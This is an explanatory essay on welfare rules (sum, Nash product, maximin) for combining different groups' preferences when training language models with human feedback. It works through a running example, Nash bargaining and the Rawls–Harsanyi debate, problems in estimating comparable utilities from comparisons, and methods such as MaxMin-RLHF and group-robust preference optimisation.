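The product comes from the theory of bargaining. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) asked what agreement two rational parties should reach, given what they could obtain together and what each would get if the talks failed. The outcome if talks fail is called the disagreement point. Nash required the agreement to be efficient, so that no alternative is better for one party and no worse for the other. It must also treat the parties alike if their positions are alike, and stay the same if either party's utilities are rescaled. Finally, removing options that the parties would not have chosen must not change the agreement, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The only solution that meets all four conditions is the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point.

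The running example shows why. We take zero as the disagreement point and rescale the utilities as before, so that B gives each group 1. Suppose the groups could have any two utilities, neither below zero, that add up to at most 2. Efficiency and equal treatment would then give each group 1. If we then remove every pair of utilities that A, B, C and their lotteries can't provide, (1, 1) is still available because B provides it. By the last condition, the groups still choose that pair, so they choose B.

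Nash's theorem picks a single agreement, but a welfare rule has to rank policies. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura gave axioms for such a ranking in 1979, with zero utility set at the worst possible outcome for everyone. D'Aspremont and Gevers define the rule relative to any fixed status quo and point out that it does not rank options that leave someone no better off than the status quo.

The product's main attraction for a designer is that its ranking doesn't depend on the unit used for each group's utility. Doubling all of group 2's numbers doubles every product, so the ranking stays the same. The sum requires comparable units across groups, and leximin comparable levels. The product's ranking depends on proportional changes in utility. Moving from B to C lowers group 1's utility by a quarter and raises group 2's by only an eighth, so the product falls.

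However, the product depends on what counts as zero. Adding 10 to each of group 1's utilities would make the product select C. In a wage negotiation, the disagreement point is fairly clear because it is what each side gets if the talks fail. For a chatbot, it might be a refusal to answer, the current model's reply or no chatbot at all, and groups value these differently. A developer who picks the baseline can therefore influence the result. A defender can reply that picking one makes the designer ask what each group would have otherwise, which is a sensible question, but I don't think that answers the objection.

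*GTAlign* (2025), a training method for language models, shows the same dependence. It combines the user's welfare with a welfare score for the model by taking the square root of their product, partly because joint welfare should be zero whenever either side's is zero. That requirement is reasonable only if a score of zero means that side gets nothing worth having.

*Bargaining and Justice* (1985) makes a different objection to the product by rejecting independence of irrelevant alternatives. The running example gives some reason to doubt that condition. When A was available, B was a concession by group 1. If we delete A, the product still selects B, but B is now group 1's favourite, so group 2 might fairly ask for more.

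### Looking only at the worst-off

The philosopher John Rawls made the minimum famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in it, and argued that they would judge institutions by how well the worst-off do. Harsanyi had already used a similar thought experiment to defend the sum. If you don't know which user in the running example you will be, your expected utility from a response is the average of all users' utilities, so you maximize it by choosing A. Someone who prepares for the worst case chooses C.

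Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that preparing for the worst is irrational. Someone who did so would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one in New York because the flight to Chicago might crash. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, held that a maximin criterion for fair distribution is very different from a maximin rule for choice under uncertainty, and defended the first without relying on the second.

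The minimum can also be defended without the veil. Sen objected that the sum takes account only of gains and losses, not of how well off people are. If a disability halves the utility that a person gets from any income, maximising the sum gives that person less income than others. In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond proposed an axiom that gives priority to the worse-off person instead. Suppose one person is worse off than another under both of two policies, the two disagree about which is better, and nobody else is affected. Under the axiom, the policy that the worse-off person prefers is at least as good. Together with some standard conditions, the axiom leads to leximin. It favours B over A because group 2 is worse off under both. But it would do so however much group 1 lost, so anyone who doubts maximin will probably doubt the axiom too.

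Harsanyi makes the same objection to maximin as a principle of distribution. Suppose a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under maximin, the doctor treats the second patient. In the running example, moving from B to C lowers group 1's utility by 1.5 and raises group 2's by only 0.5. Even if group 1's utility from B were 60, maximin would still select C.

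Rawls replied that maximin is meant for large institutions, not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi answered that scale is irrelevant, since a health service could face the same choice for several hundred thousand people. I find Harsanyi convincing on scale, but Rawls could still say that his principle was about the distribution of basic liberties and other goods that everyone needs, not about satisfaction with particular outcomes. In that case, the principle would be a poor reason to apply maximin to reward-model scores.

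Harsanyi conceded that maximin could be a useful approximation in practice, because it requires less detailed comparisons between people's utilities. He also thought it would usually lead to much the same choices as maximizing the sum.

### Whose preferences count, and for how much

So far each group has counted equally, although group 1 has 60% of the users. Counting each person equally means multiplying each group's utility by the group's share of users before taking the sum, or raising it to the power of that share before taking the product.

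| Rule | Best policy if groups count equally | Best policy if persons count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | A |
| Product | B | B 80% of the time, A 20% |
| Minimum | C | C |

The lottery in the second row gives the groups 6.8 and 3.4. The maximin choice, by contrast, doesn't depend on group size, so C would still win if group 2 had only one member.

Zhong and colleagues take the parties and their weights as given, so the designer needs some other basis for choosing them. A good reason to weight people equally, rather than groups, is that group boundaries are partly arbitrary. Suppose the designer splits group 2 into two groups with the same preferences. If groups count equally, the sums become 12 for A, 14 for B and 13.5 for C, so B wins although no user's preferences have changed. If people count equally, the split makes no difference. But a small group may then have almost no influence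 on the sum. Some designers will want to guarantee it more, perhaps because its members share a history of being ignored, but they should be able to say why this group qualifies and others don't.

The designer also has to decide whether to apply the rule to each prompt separately or to the policy as a whole. Suppose half of all prompts are like the one from the grieving user, and the other half are the reverse, with the two groups' utilities swapped. Maximin applied prompt by prompt always selects the equal compromise and gives both groups 4.5. A policy that gives each group its favourite on the prompts it cares about most gives both an average of 5.5. All three rules choose that policy if they look at the whole, so a designer who wants to protect the worst-off should usually avoid doing it one prompt at a time. (The sum gives the same answer either way.)

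All this assumes that the people who give feedback have some claim to decide the outcome. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that they often have a different role. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Coyne places OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) here, since its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants for annotation work partly by agreement with those preferences. Annotators may instead supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, like a small legislature, so that their decisions give developers a reason to act even when the developers disagree.

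Of these roles, only authority clearly calls for a welfare rule. If annotators stand in for the designers, a label that the designers would reject is a mistake. If annotators judge whether a medication dose is correct, a 60:40 split is a reason to consult better experts, not to recommend a dose in between. The case is less clear when annotators provide evidence about a community's preferences. Designers can estimate how many users would find a reply offensive without a welfare rule, but they need one to decide what to do when users are divided.

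Authority doesn't settle which rule to use, either. Coyne mentions majority rule as the usual default but says the choice of rule needs further moral argument. Authority also requires that the annotators be a random or representative sample of the population and that the developer has agreed to be bound by them. A developer who removes annotators for disagreeing with the company, then describes the model as reflecting the public's values, claims a legitimacy the process didn't have.

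Coyne recommends separate pipelines for separate qualities of a response, and the reply to the grieving user shows why. The helpline number it gives is either right or wrong, but reasonable people disagree about whether it should mention faith, and no independent standard can settle the question. The developer may decide that question alone or let users decide it. If users decide, the developer needs a welfare rule for that part of the reply.

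### An early test with consensus statements

Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind used the isoelastic family to help people find agreement on political questions. Across training and testing, they recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of four or five, who wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A version of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, drafted 16 candidate statements from each group's opinions. A reward model then used each person's written opinion to predict how much they would agree with each draft, and a welfare rule combined these predictions to select a statement. This made it easy to change the rule without retraining the language model.

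With the utilitarian rule, the system worked well for its time. Participants rated its best statement above the best opinion written by another member of their group 65% of the time. On questions that had divided a group, in 41% of rounds it produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. The statements also reflected the opinions of the specific people in the group. When the researchers left out someone's opinion without telling them, that person rated their agreement about half a point lower on a seven-point scale.

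The researchers also compared the sum, the product and the minimum directly in an experiment. None of the rules produced the statements that scored best by its own standard, though each should have. In the only difference clearly beyond chance, the statements chosen by the sum scored higher on the minimum than those chosen by the minimum itself.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that even the utilitarian version raised agreement among the strongest dissenters, so the other rules could add little. This fits Harsanyi's expectation that the rules will usually agree. I think the candidates also help explain the null result. All 16 drafts came from a model trained to write consensus statements, so they were probably more like 16 versions of B than a choice between A, B and C. About half the questions also hadn't divided the group. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the choice of rule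 doesn't matter, though it suggests that a good supply of compromise responses can matter more.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies search algorithms to the same problem, aiming to raise the satisfaction of the least satisfied participant. It uses questions and opinions from the Habermas Machine, a later system for writing consensus statements. To score a statement, it gives a language model one participant's opinion at a time, measures how unlikely the statement is according to the model, and takes the worst result. This is cheaper than asking people, but a statement can be easy to predict from someone's opinion without that person agreeing with it. Bakker and colleagues found no difference between the rules, and these scores can't show whether participants would notice one.

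In their comparison, Bakker and colleagues also assumed, as they state, that different people's predicted agreement scores are comparable. They trained the reward model only on choices between pairs of statements, and such choices can't establish that the scores are comparable across people.

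## Estimating group utilities that can be compared

Anyone who fits utilities to comparisons faces the same difficulty, and how serious it is depends on the welfare rule.

| Rule | What the designer must know | Changes that never affect the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | The unit: a gain of 1 means the same for every group | Adding a different constant to each group's utilities |
| Minimum | The level: groups with a utility of 4 are equally well off | Adding one constant to all utilities, or multiplying them all by one positive number |
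| Product | The zero: a meaningful starting point for each group | Multiplying each group's utilities by its own positive number |

Comparisons supply less than this. Write s for the amount of noise in a group's answers. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

P(y preferred to y′) = σ((u(y) − u(y′)) / s)

Comparisons still do not determine utility levels. They determine only the ratio of each utility gap to the noise scale s, so a designer can compare the sizes of two groups' gaps only by assuming that both groups answer with equal noise.

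### How the missing information changes the winner

Adding 20 to every utility in the running example leaves the gaps between utilities unchanged, and therefore all the comparisons too. The sum still selects A and the minimum still selects C, but the product now selects A instead of B, since A scores 30 × 21 = 630 and B scores 26 × 24 = 624. If the designer must choose a single response, the product switches from B to A at a constant of 14. If the designer allows lotteries, the lottery with the highest product gives A some probability once the constant passes 2, and all of it once the constant reaches 26.

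Zhong and colleagues use such a constant. They model each group's reward as a weighted sum of a response's features plus a number C₀, which is the same for all groups and large enough to make every utility positive. They note that C₀ cancels from every comparison and that different values may lead to different policies, so their guarantees hold only for the value the designer fixed. When C₀ is large, the ratios between utilities are close to 1, and the product of utilities ranks policies almost as their sum does. A designer who sets C₀ high to make sure utilities are positive may therefore train a model that is labeled Nash but is nearly utilitarian.

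Units cause a different problem. Suppose group 2's true utilities are double those in the table, but its members answer twice as noisily. They will still choose C over B 62% of the time, because a gap of 1 with s = 2 gives the same probability as a gap of 0.5 with s = 1. With the doubled utilities, the sum selects B (14, against 12 for A) instead of A, and the minimum selects B (6, against 4.5 for C) instead of C. The product still selects B. A designer who wrongly assumed equal noise would estimate the utilities in the original table and choose A by the sum. People answer noisily when they are hurried, tired or confused by the instructions, so assuming equal noise gives less weight to groups that work in worse conditions.

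Utility levels matter most for the minimum. Adding 6 to group 2's utilities alone changes no comparison, but it gives A the highest minimum, at 7.

The product requires less information than the sum or the minimum. Comparisons measure differences in utility, so if annotators also compare each candidate with a baseline reply, such as the current model's, the designer learns each group's gain over the baseline in that group's own unit. The product of gains requires nothing more. The sum would still require a common unit, and the minimum would require both a common unit and groups that are equally well off under the baseline. The designer still has to justify the choice of baseline.

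### What one comparison per person leaves out

So far the designer has known each annotator's group, but many datasets are anonymous, with as few as one comparison per person. Halpern and colleagues point out that such data can't be used to tell a population that is indifferent between two replies from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences, because half the answers favour each reply in both cases. A utilitarian may not mind, since the two replies also have the same average utility in both cases. But in the split population, either reply leaves half the people badly off, and a compromise could be much better.

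Even the average can be impossible to learn, as in the earlier example where a minority of just under 5% had a strong preference that the pooled choices didn't reveal. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that the expected reward cannot be learned from anonymous preferences when people differ.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, seem to prove the opposite: one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. In their model, each person has a preference vector θ, a list of weights on a response's features. Each person answers one question about two responses whose features differ in a random direction q. Counting a preference for the first response as 1 and for the second as 0, they show that

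average of (answer × q) = c × (average θ)

where c depends only on the number of features. This works because, for any one person, the directions that they favour are spread symmetrically around θ.

The two results are compatible because Ge and colleagues give every preference vector a length of 1, so everyone's preferences are equally strong overall. This rules out a small minority that cares far more than everyone else. Ge and colleagues also assume that a designer can find two responses that differ in any chosen direction. That may be hard in practice, because Zhang and colleagues rarely found a traditional answer among ordinary model outputs.

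### Two answers, three options or a stopwatch

Asking each person twice distinguishes an indifferent population from a divided one. Suppose annotators compare y and z twice, in settings different enough that they don't just repeat their first answer. Half of them will contradict themselves if the population is indifferent, but only about 1% will if it is split between utility gaps of +5 and −5.

Ge and colleagues prove a general version, in which two comparisons per person are enough to estimate the second moment of the preference vectors, and therefore the variance of people's utilities for any response. In principle, two comparisons per person also determine the whole distribution. The number of people needed for the second moment grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, but finer detail requires many more. With 100 features, the paper's bound for the third moment grows with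 101¹¹, or about 10²², if each person answers two questions, and with only 100² if each answers three. These are upper bounds, and a better method might need far fewer people.

How much detail a designer needs depends on the rule. The first two moments are enough for a rule that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average utility. Nash welfare has to be approximated, and the designer must know that all utilities lie in some positive range. For a range of 1 to 10, as in the running example, the error bound in Ge and colleagues guarantees that the designer can distinguish B from A with two moments, but needs four to distinguish B from C.

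They also show that a single graded answer per person, recording whether the preference is strong, can identify the distribution. This requires more control over the responses, because the size of the difference between them matters as well as its direction. "Strong" must also mean the same utility gap to everyone, which is another form of the comparability problem. They do not estimate how many people this would take.

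Another option is to show people three responses and ask which is best. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study a model in which people's utilities for the responses follow a joint normal distribution. They prove that pairwise choices can't reveal the correlations, such as whether people who like A tend to dislike C, but that best-of-three choices can. For instance, in the running example, if the two groups are equal in size and always choose their favourite, every pair of responses splits 50:50, just as it would if people's tastes were random. When people choose from all three, A and C each get half the choices and B gets none, whereas random tastes would give each response a third. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports a similar conclusion from Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that binary labels can mix up the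 preferences of different subpopulations and recommend richer feedback.

This method doesn't recover levels of utility, because adding the same amount to all of one person's utilities leaves that person's choices unchanged. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues therefore set each person's average utility to zero and fix the overall scale. Choices alone also can't show how strongly one person feels compared with another. If people always choose their favourite, multiplying one person's utilities by ten changes none of their answers, however many questions they face. The model gets this information from its assumption of a normal distribution.

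Response times may supply some of the missing information, since people tend to decide faster when they care more. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options, at an average speed v equal to the utility gap, and chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold b on either side. The chance of choosing the better option is σ(2bv), so choices alone identify only the product of threshold and gap. The average decision time is (b/v) · tanh(bv), so combining it with the choices separates the threshold from the gap. Group 2's 62% could come from a small gap with careful answers, or from a gap twice as large with a threshold half as high. The choices would be identical, but the hastier group would decide in a quarter of the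 time on average.

Their estimator weights each choice according to how long it took. The average of these weighted choices converges to the population's average utility gap, even if each anonymous annotator answers only once. With enough data, this removes the distortion that Gölz and colleagues proved unavoidable when only choices are observed.

This works only under strong conditions. Everyone must share the same threshold, which Echenique and colleagues say is equivalent to equal noise. If thresholds vary, their estimate converges to the lowest one in the population, so a few hasty annotators could distort the result. Reading time is also a problem because the time it takes to read two chatbot replies varies a lot. They can correct for a fixed delay before a person starts deciding, but they leave random delays to future work. A designer who knows each person's group could estimate a separate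 threshold for each group, so that noise would have to be equal only within groups. Even then, a given utility gap would have to produce evidence at the same speed for everyone.

The evidence from real people is encouraging but limited. Echenique and colleagues used 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared each method's estimate with the average of separate estimates for each person, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. Using response times raised the similarity from about 0.994 to 0.998. The gain is small, and the task had two features and very little to read. Standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, though they would be easy to add.

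### Forming the groups

Richer feedback from anonymous people can support a rule that applies to individuals, but a rule for groups also requires a way to decide who belongs to each group.

The most direct way to estimate each group's utility is to record which group people belong to when they give feedback, as Zhong and colleagues do. They fit all the groups' rewards together, assuming the rewards depend on a few shared combinations of features, so data from other groups can improve the estimate for a group with little data. Their error bound is better than the one for separate fitting only when there are many groups, so the method offers little help with two. Members of a recorded group may also disagree with each other. Fitting one reward to their comparisons is then pooled training on a smaller scale, and it applies the Borda rule within the group.

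Demographic categories are easier to collect, but they may have little to do with the disagreement in question. Suppose the users in the running example come equally from two countries. Group 1 makes up 70% of users in one and 50% in the other, which gives the same 60% overall. Even if a designer could measure each country's average utilities perfectly, the table would look like this:

| Response | First country | Second country | Minimum |
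|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Both countries prefer A on average, so the sum, the product and the minimum all select it. Applying maximin across countries therefore still leaves 40% of users with a utility of 1. This is a realistic worry, because Zhang and colleagues found that country explained little of the variation in people's choices.

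Clustering identifies groups from the annotators' answers. The usual method is expectation–maximisation, which starts with a guess at each group's size and utilities, then repeats two steps. It first calculates the probability that each annotator belongs to each group, given their answers. It then updates the group sizes and refits each group's utilities, weighting every annotator's comparisons by those probabilities. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes recent methods that use this procedure to train a separate policy for each inferred type, but a designer could also use the inferred utilities in a welfare rule.

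How well this works depends on the questions. In the running example, an annotator who chooses B over A has a 97% probability of belonging to group 2, while one who chooses C over B has only a 69% probability. If each person answers only one uninformative question, the method can barely tell the groups apart. The designer must also choose the number of groups, and if the designer chooses two, the method will find two even if people vary continuously, as they did in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. The method can also group people by how carefully they answer instead of by what they value. A cluster of annotators who answer at random would appear to value all responses equally. If that value were the lowest in the table, every policy would have the same minimum, and maximin could not choose between them.

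All three approaches also assume that people don't form or join a group just to gain influence.

### Labels without stable preferences

A more basic objection is that many labels may not express preferences at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make up an opinion on the spot. They divide annotators' responses into four types:

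- non-attitudes, where the person has no view
- constructed preferences, which depend on what the question brings to mind
- measurement artifacts, such as a misread task
- genuine preferences

The same person sometimes gives very similar items different scores on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs of very similar items scored by the same person. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the figure was 36%. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated two versions of a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

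Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases from PRISM in which a person's scores for an identical item differed by at least 15 points. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one a genuine but unsettled preference. They classified only cases where the person had been inconsistent, so these figures don't mean that most labels reflect non-attitudes. The data are also ratings, and someone whose ratings drift might still choose consistently between two replies. Still, inconsistency was common enough to affect utility estimates. If half of group 2's members answered at random, the group would choose C over A 74% of the time instead of 97%. Its estimated utility gap between them would fall from 3.5 to about 1, so the group would seem to care less than a third as much as it does.

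One response is to give each annotator a separate noise level in the statistical model. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the four types need different treatment, because a designer should exclude or down-weight a non-attitude but fix the instructions if they caused an artifact. They also found that errors don't cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm judgment on 18.6% of prompts.

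That last result is also a reason to be careful when removing inconsistent annotators to improve data quality. Here, filtering removed mostly the more permissive annotators, so it also changed whose views counted. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the final reward model.

A designer can check for much of this with little extra work. Repeating a few items in a later session tests whether answers are stable over time. Rewording an item or swapping the order of the replies tests for sensitivity to presentation, and asking several questions about the same value tests whether a person's answers are consistent. The repeated items can also serve as the second comparison that separates indifference from a split. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether observed disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, ties hidden by forced choice, or both.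 Letting people say they have no preference makes these easier to tell apart.

For a welfare rule, it may not matter much whether someone answers at random because they have no opinion or because they are indifferent, since in both cases they lose little whichever reply wins. But someone who answers at random because they are a careless annotator might care a great deal about the reply as a user.

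Consistency checks don't detect when groups interpret the same instruction differently. If one group reads "helpful" as "informative" and another reads it as "emotionally supportive", both can answer consistently while judging different things. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking for this with interviews, or with statistical tests for items that work differently in different groups. Without these checks, a designer may mistake the effects of a vague instruction for a conflict of values.

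### Normalisations and what they assume

Comparisons don't fix the scale or the zero of a utility, so every method sets them by a convention, called a normalisation. In the running example, the normalisation matters as much as the welfare rule. The table shows the best single response under three normalisations.

| Normalisation | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original utilities | A | C | B |
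| Stretch each group's utilities to run from 0 to 1 | B | B | B |
| Give each group's utilities an average of 0 and a variance of 1 | B | B | Undefined |

Zhong and colleagues keep the utilities as fitted, which makes units comparable only if noise is equal across groups. To compare levels, they rely on the form of the reward. Because C₀ is the same for every group, a response whose features are all zero is worth the same to everyone. The comparisons provide no evidence for this assumption, and features from a language model have no natural zero.

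Rescaling each group's utilities to run from 0 to 1 assumes that every group has the same amount at stake between its best and worst responses. A nearly indifferent group then has as much influence as one with a great deal to lose. The result also depends on which responses are on the list. Suppose we add a reply that mocks faith, worth 0 to group 1 and −10 to group 2. After rescaling, the gaps between group 2's utilities for the other responses shrink, and A again has the highest sum. Group 2 loses influence over the other responses because it strongly dislikes one that nobody would choose.

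Halpern and colleagues, like Gölz and colleagues, use a looser version in which utilities must lie between 0 and 1 but need not fill the range. This allows for some people caring less than others, but it still assumes that nobody's stakes exceed a common maximum. It also doesn't by itself show who cares less.

Ge and colleagues use unit-length vectors, which equalise the overall strength of people's preferences across all features but still let one person care more than another about a particular choice. This seems fairer than rescaling utilities separately for each prompt, because a group can have little at stake in one conversation and a lot in another. It is no better supported than per-prompt rescaling as a claim about welfare, but a designer could defend it as a way of giving everyone an equal say.

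Cherapanamjeri and colleagues set each person's average utility to zero, which discards information about utility levels. This doesn't change which response has the highest sum, but the minimum would then treat everyone as equally well off on average, and the product has no meaning when some utilities are negative. A designer who wants to use the minimum or the product should measure gains from a named baseline reply, and check whether the same response is still selected after a plausible change in each group's noise.

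## Training one policy for maximin or Nash welfare

Standard training maximises the average of a single reward, which can be a weighted sum of the groups' rewards. Maximin and Nash welfare don't fit this form because they take the minimum or product of the groups' average utilities, which depend on everything the policy does. Most training methods therefore rely on the fact that every maximin or Nash optimum also maximises some weighted sum of the groups' utilities, with weights determined by the welfare rule.

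### The weights behind each rule

The fact holds because a policy can be a lottery. If we plot group 1's utility against group 2's, the lotteries over A, B and C fill the triangle between the three responses. This triangle is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For any rule in the isoelastic family with ρ ≤ 1, the utility pairs better than the optimum form a second convex set, which doesn't overlap the first. A straight line can therefore separate the two sets, and its slope gives the weights. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, also use convexity for tasks with many steps. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, and the possible frequencies form a convex set.

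In the running example, the weighted sum selects A when the ratio of group 2's weight to group 1's is below 4/3, B when it is between 4/3 and 3, and C when it is above 3. The ratio must therefore be between 4/3 and 3 for Nash welfare and at least 3 for maximin.

Without lotteries, the equivalence can fail. Suppose B gave the groups 5.2 and 4 instead of 6 and 4. It would still have the highest product of the three responses (20.8, against 20.25 for C). But in a weighted sum, B would beat A only if group 2's weight were at least 1.6 times group 1's, and beat C only if it were at most 1.4 times. No weights meet both conditions, so no weighted sum would select B. If lotteries were allowed, B would no longer have the highest product, because a lottery that gives A 23% of the time and C otherwise has a product of 21.3.

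For Nash welfare, the weights come from the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises welfare fastest. Maximising the product is the same as maximising its logarithm, log U₁ + log U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are the groups' average utilities. Its gradient is

(1/U₁) · ∇U₁ + (1/U₂) · ∇U₂

so each group's weight is one over its current utility. At B the weights are 1/6 and 1/4, a ratio of 1.5, which is inside the range that selects B. For the isoelastic family as a whole, the weights are proportional to U₁^(ρ−1) and U₂^(ρ−1). They are equal for the sum, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, all the weight goes to the worst-off group. At B the ratio is 1.5^(1−ρ), which stays between 4/3 and 3 as long as ρ is between about −1.7 and 0.29. This is why B alone was the best policy for those values of ρ. If persons count equally, the developer also multiplies each weight by the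 group's share of users.

The right weights depend on the utilities at the optimum, which nobody knows before training. So a developer has to estimate the utilities under the current policy, set the weights, update the policy and repeat. The size of each update matters a lot, as the Nash weights in the running example show.

| Current policy | Group 2's weight divided by group 1's | Response with the highest weighted sum |
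|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | C |
| B | 1.5 | B |
| C | 1 | A |
| Even lottery between A and C | 2.6 | B |

A developer who started from C and trained to the optimum in every round would alternate between A and C and never reach B. The developer can avoid this by making small updates, or by setting the weights from the average of all policies so far. After C and A, that average is the even lottery between them, and every later round adds B to the average.

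Fixed weights also leave ties. When each person counts equally, the product is highest when the policy chooses B 80% of the time and A 20%, giving utilities of 6.8 and 3.4. The weight ratio at that point is 4/3, which gives A, B and every mixture of them the same weighted sum, so training on those weights could end at any of them. A KL penalty breaks the tie, but it may not select the 80:20 lottery unless the weights account for the penalty.

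One shortcut avoids weights by computing the product or minimum of the groups' rewards for each response and training on it as an ordinary reward. This is a different objective, because it scores each response in isolation. Suppose one response gives the two groups rewards of 10 and 1, a second gives them 1 and 10, and a third gives both 2. Training on the minimum selects the third response, although choosing between the first two at random with equal probability would give both groups 5.5 on average.

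### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts all the weight on one group at a time. It starts by clustering the annotators and fitting a reward model to each cluster. It then repeats three steps:

1. Sample responses from the current policy and calculate each group's average reward.
2. Find the group with the lowest average.
3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the usual KL penalty.

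The update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in one step. The KL penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect which group is worst off.

In the running example, no response makes group 2 better off than group 1. MaxMin-RLHF would therefore select group 2 in every round, using group 1's utilities only for that comparison, and train the policy that group 2 would get on its own. With β = 1 and a starting model that gives each response equally often, that policy gives C 61% of the time, B 37% and A 2%.

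Because step 2 compares utility levels, which pairwise comparisons don't reveal, a developer needs to fix each group's zero before running the algorithm.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, using the 80:20 split over film reviews described earlier. Unlike the pooled policy, the MaxMin-RLHF policy produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so one review could please both groups.

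The larger test used Tulu2-7B and annotators simulated by GPT-4, as in the earlier accuracy test. Each group in a pair had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing, and the clustering assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to 50 prompts with those of the untrained Tulu2-7B, judging by each group's tastes. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

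| Groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled training, 1:1 | Pooled training, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1A (majority) | 57.50 | 56.00 | 55.11 |
| P1B (minority) | 60.00 | 51.97 | 45.08 |
| P2A (majority) | 54.50 | 53.73 | 53.96 |
| P2B (minority) | 56.00 | 54.00 | 45.98 |
| P3A (majority) | 57.78 | 55.85 | 56.00 |
| P3B (minority) | 55.56 | 52.62 | 45.00 |

The minority gained 10 to 15 points over pooled training at 10:1 in all three pairs, and the majority lost nothing. With 50 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 7 points, so any single row is weak evidence, but the pattern is consistent. The comparison with 10:1 may overstate the method's benefit, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe an even split of users when they fit the separate reward models. Against pooled training at 1:1, the minority gained only 8, 2 and 3 points.

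The experiment also can't show how much of the gain came from maximin itself. MaxMin-RLHF differs from the baseline both in keeping the groups' rewards separate and in maximising the minimum. Training a third model on the sum of the separate rewards would have distinguished the two effects.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do without reward models. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the formula for the optimal policy in reverse. If π is proportional to π₀ · exp(βr), then the reward must be

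r(y) = (1/β) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + constant

so a developer can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Ramesh and colleagues calculate this loss for each group and minimise the largest one. (They call the method GRPO, an abbreviation that it shares with an unrelated and more widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation.)

Their algorithm adjusts the group weights gradually instead of switching from one group to another. After each sampled comparison, it multiplies the weight of that comparison's group by exp(step size × loss), rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and updates the policy in proportion to the group's new weight. Groups with a history of high losses gain influence. A correction for sample size keeps groups with few comparisons from falling behind. If the loss is convex, as when a developer trains only the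 model's last layer, the worst-group loss of the average of the policies approaches the lowest possible value, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of steps.

However, a group's loss measures how badly the policy predicts the group's choices, not the group's utility, and some choices are unpredictable. In the running example, even a perfect fit leaves an average loss of 0.66 on group 2's choices between B and C, because the group is nearly indifferent, but only 0.09 on group 1's choices between A and B. The method can therefore give most weight to the group that cares least. In an extreme case, a group that answers at random has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, under any policy. The starting model already has a loss of 0.69 for every group, so it is the best shared policy by this standard.

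Brodkey and colleagues point out the same difference between welfare and training loss. Their benchmark is each group's best lottery, which suggests that a developer could correct for the difference by subtracting from each group's loss the lowest loss that a model trained for that group alone can reach. High loss caused by noise would then not be mistaken for neglect of the group.

Ramesh and colleagues tested a squared-loss version of their method on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they treated a country's most common answer as preferred to another answer chosen at random, so the training data did not reflect disagreement within a country. Compared with the same training without group weights, the method lowered the worst group's loss, raised that group's accuracy and narrowed the gap between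 the best- and worst-served countries.

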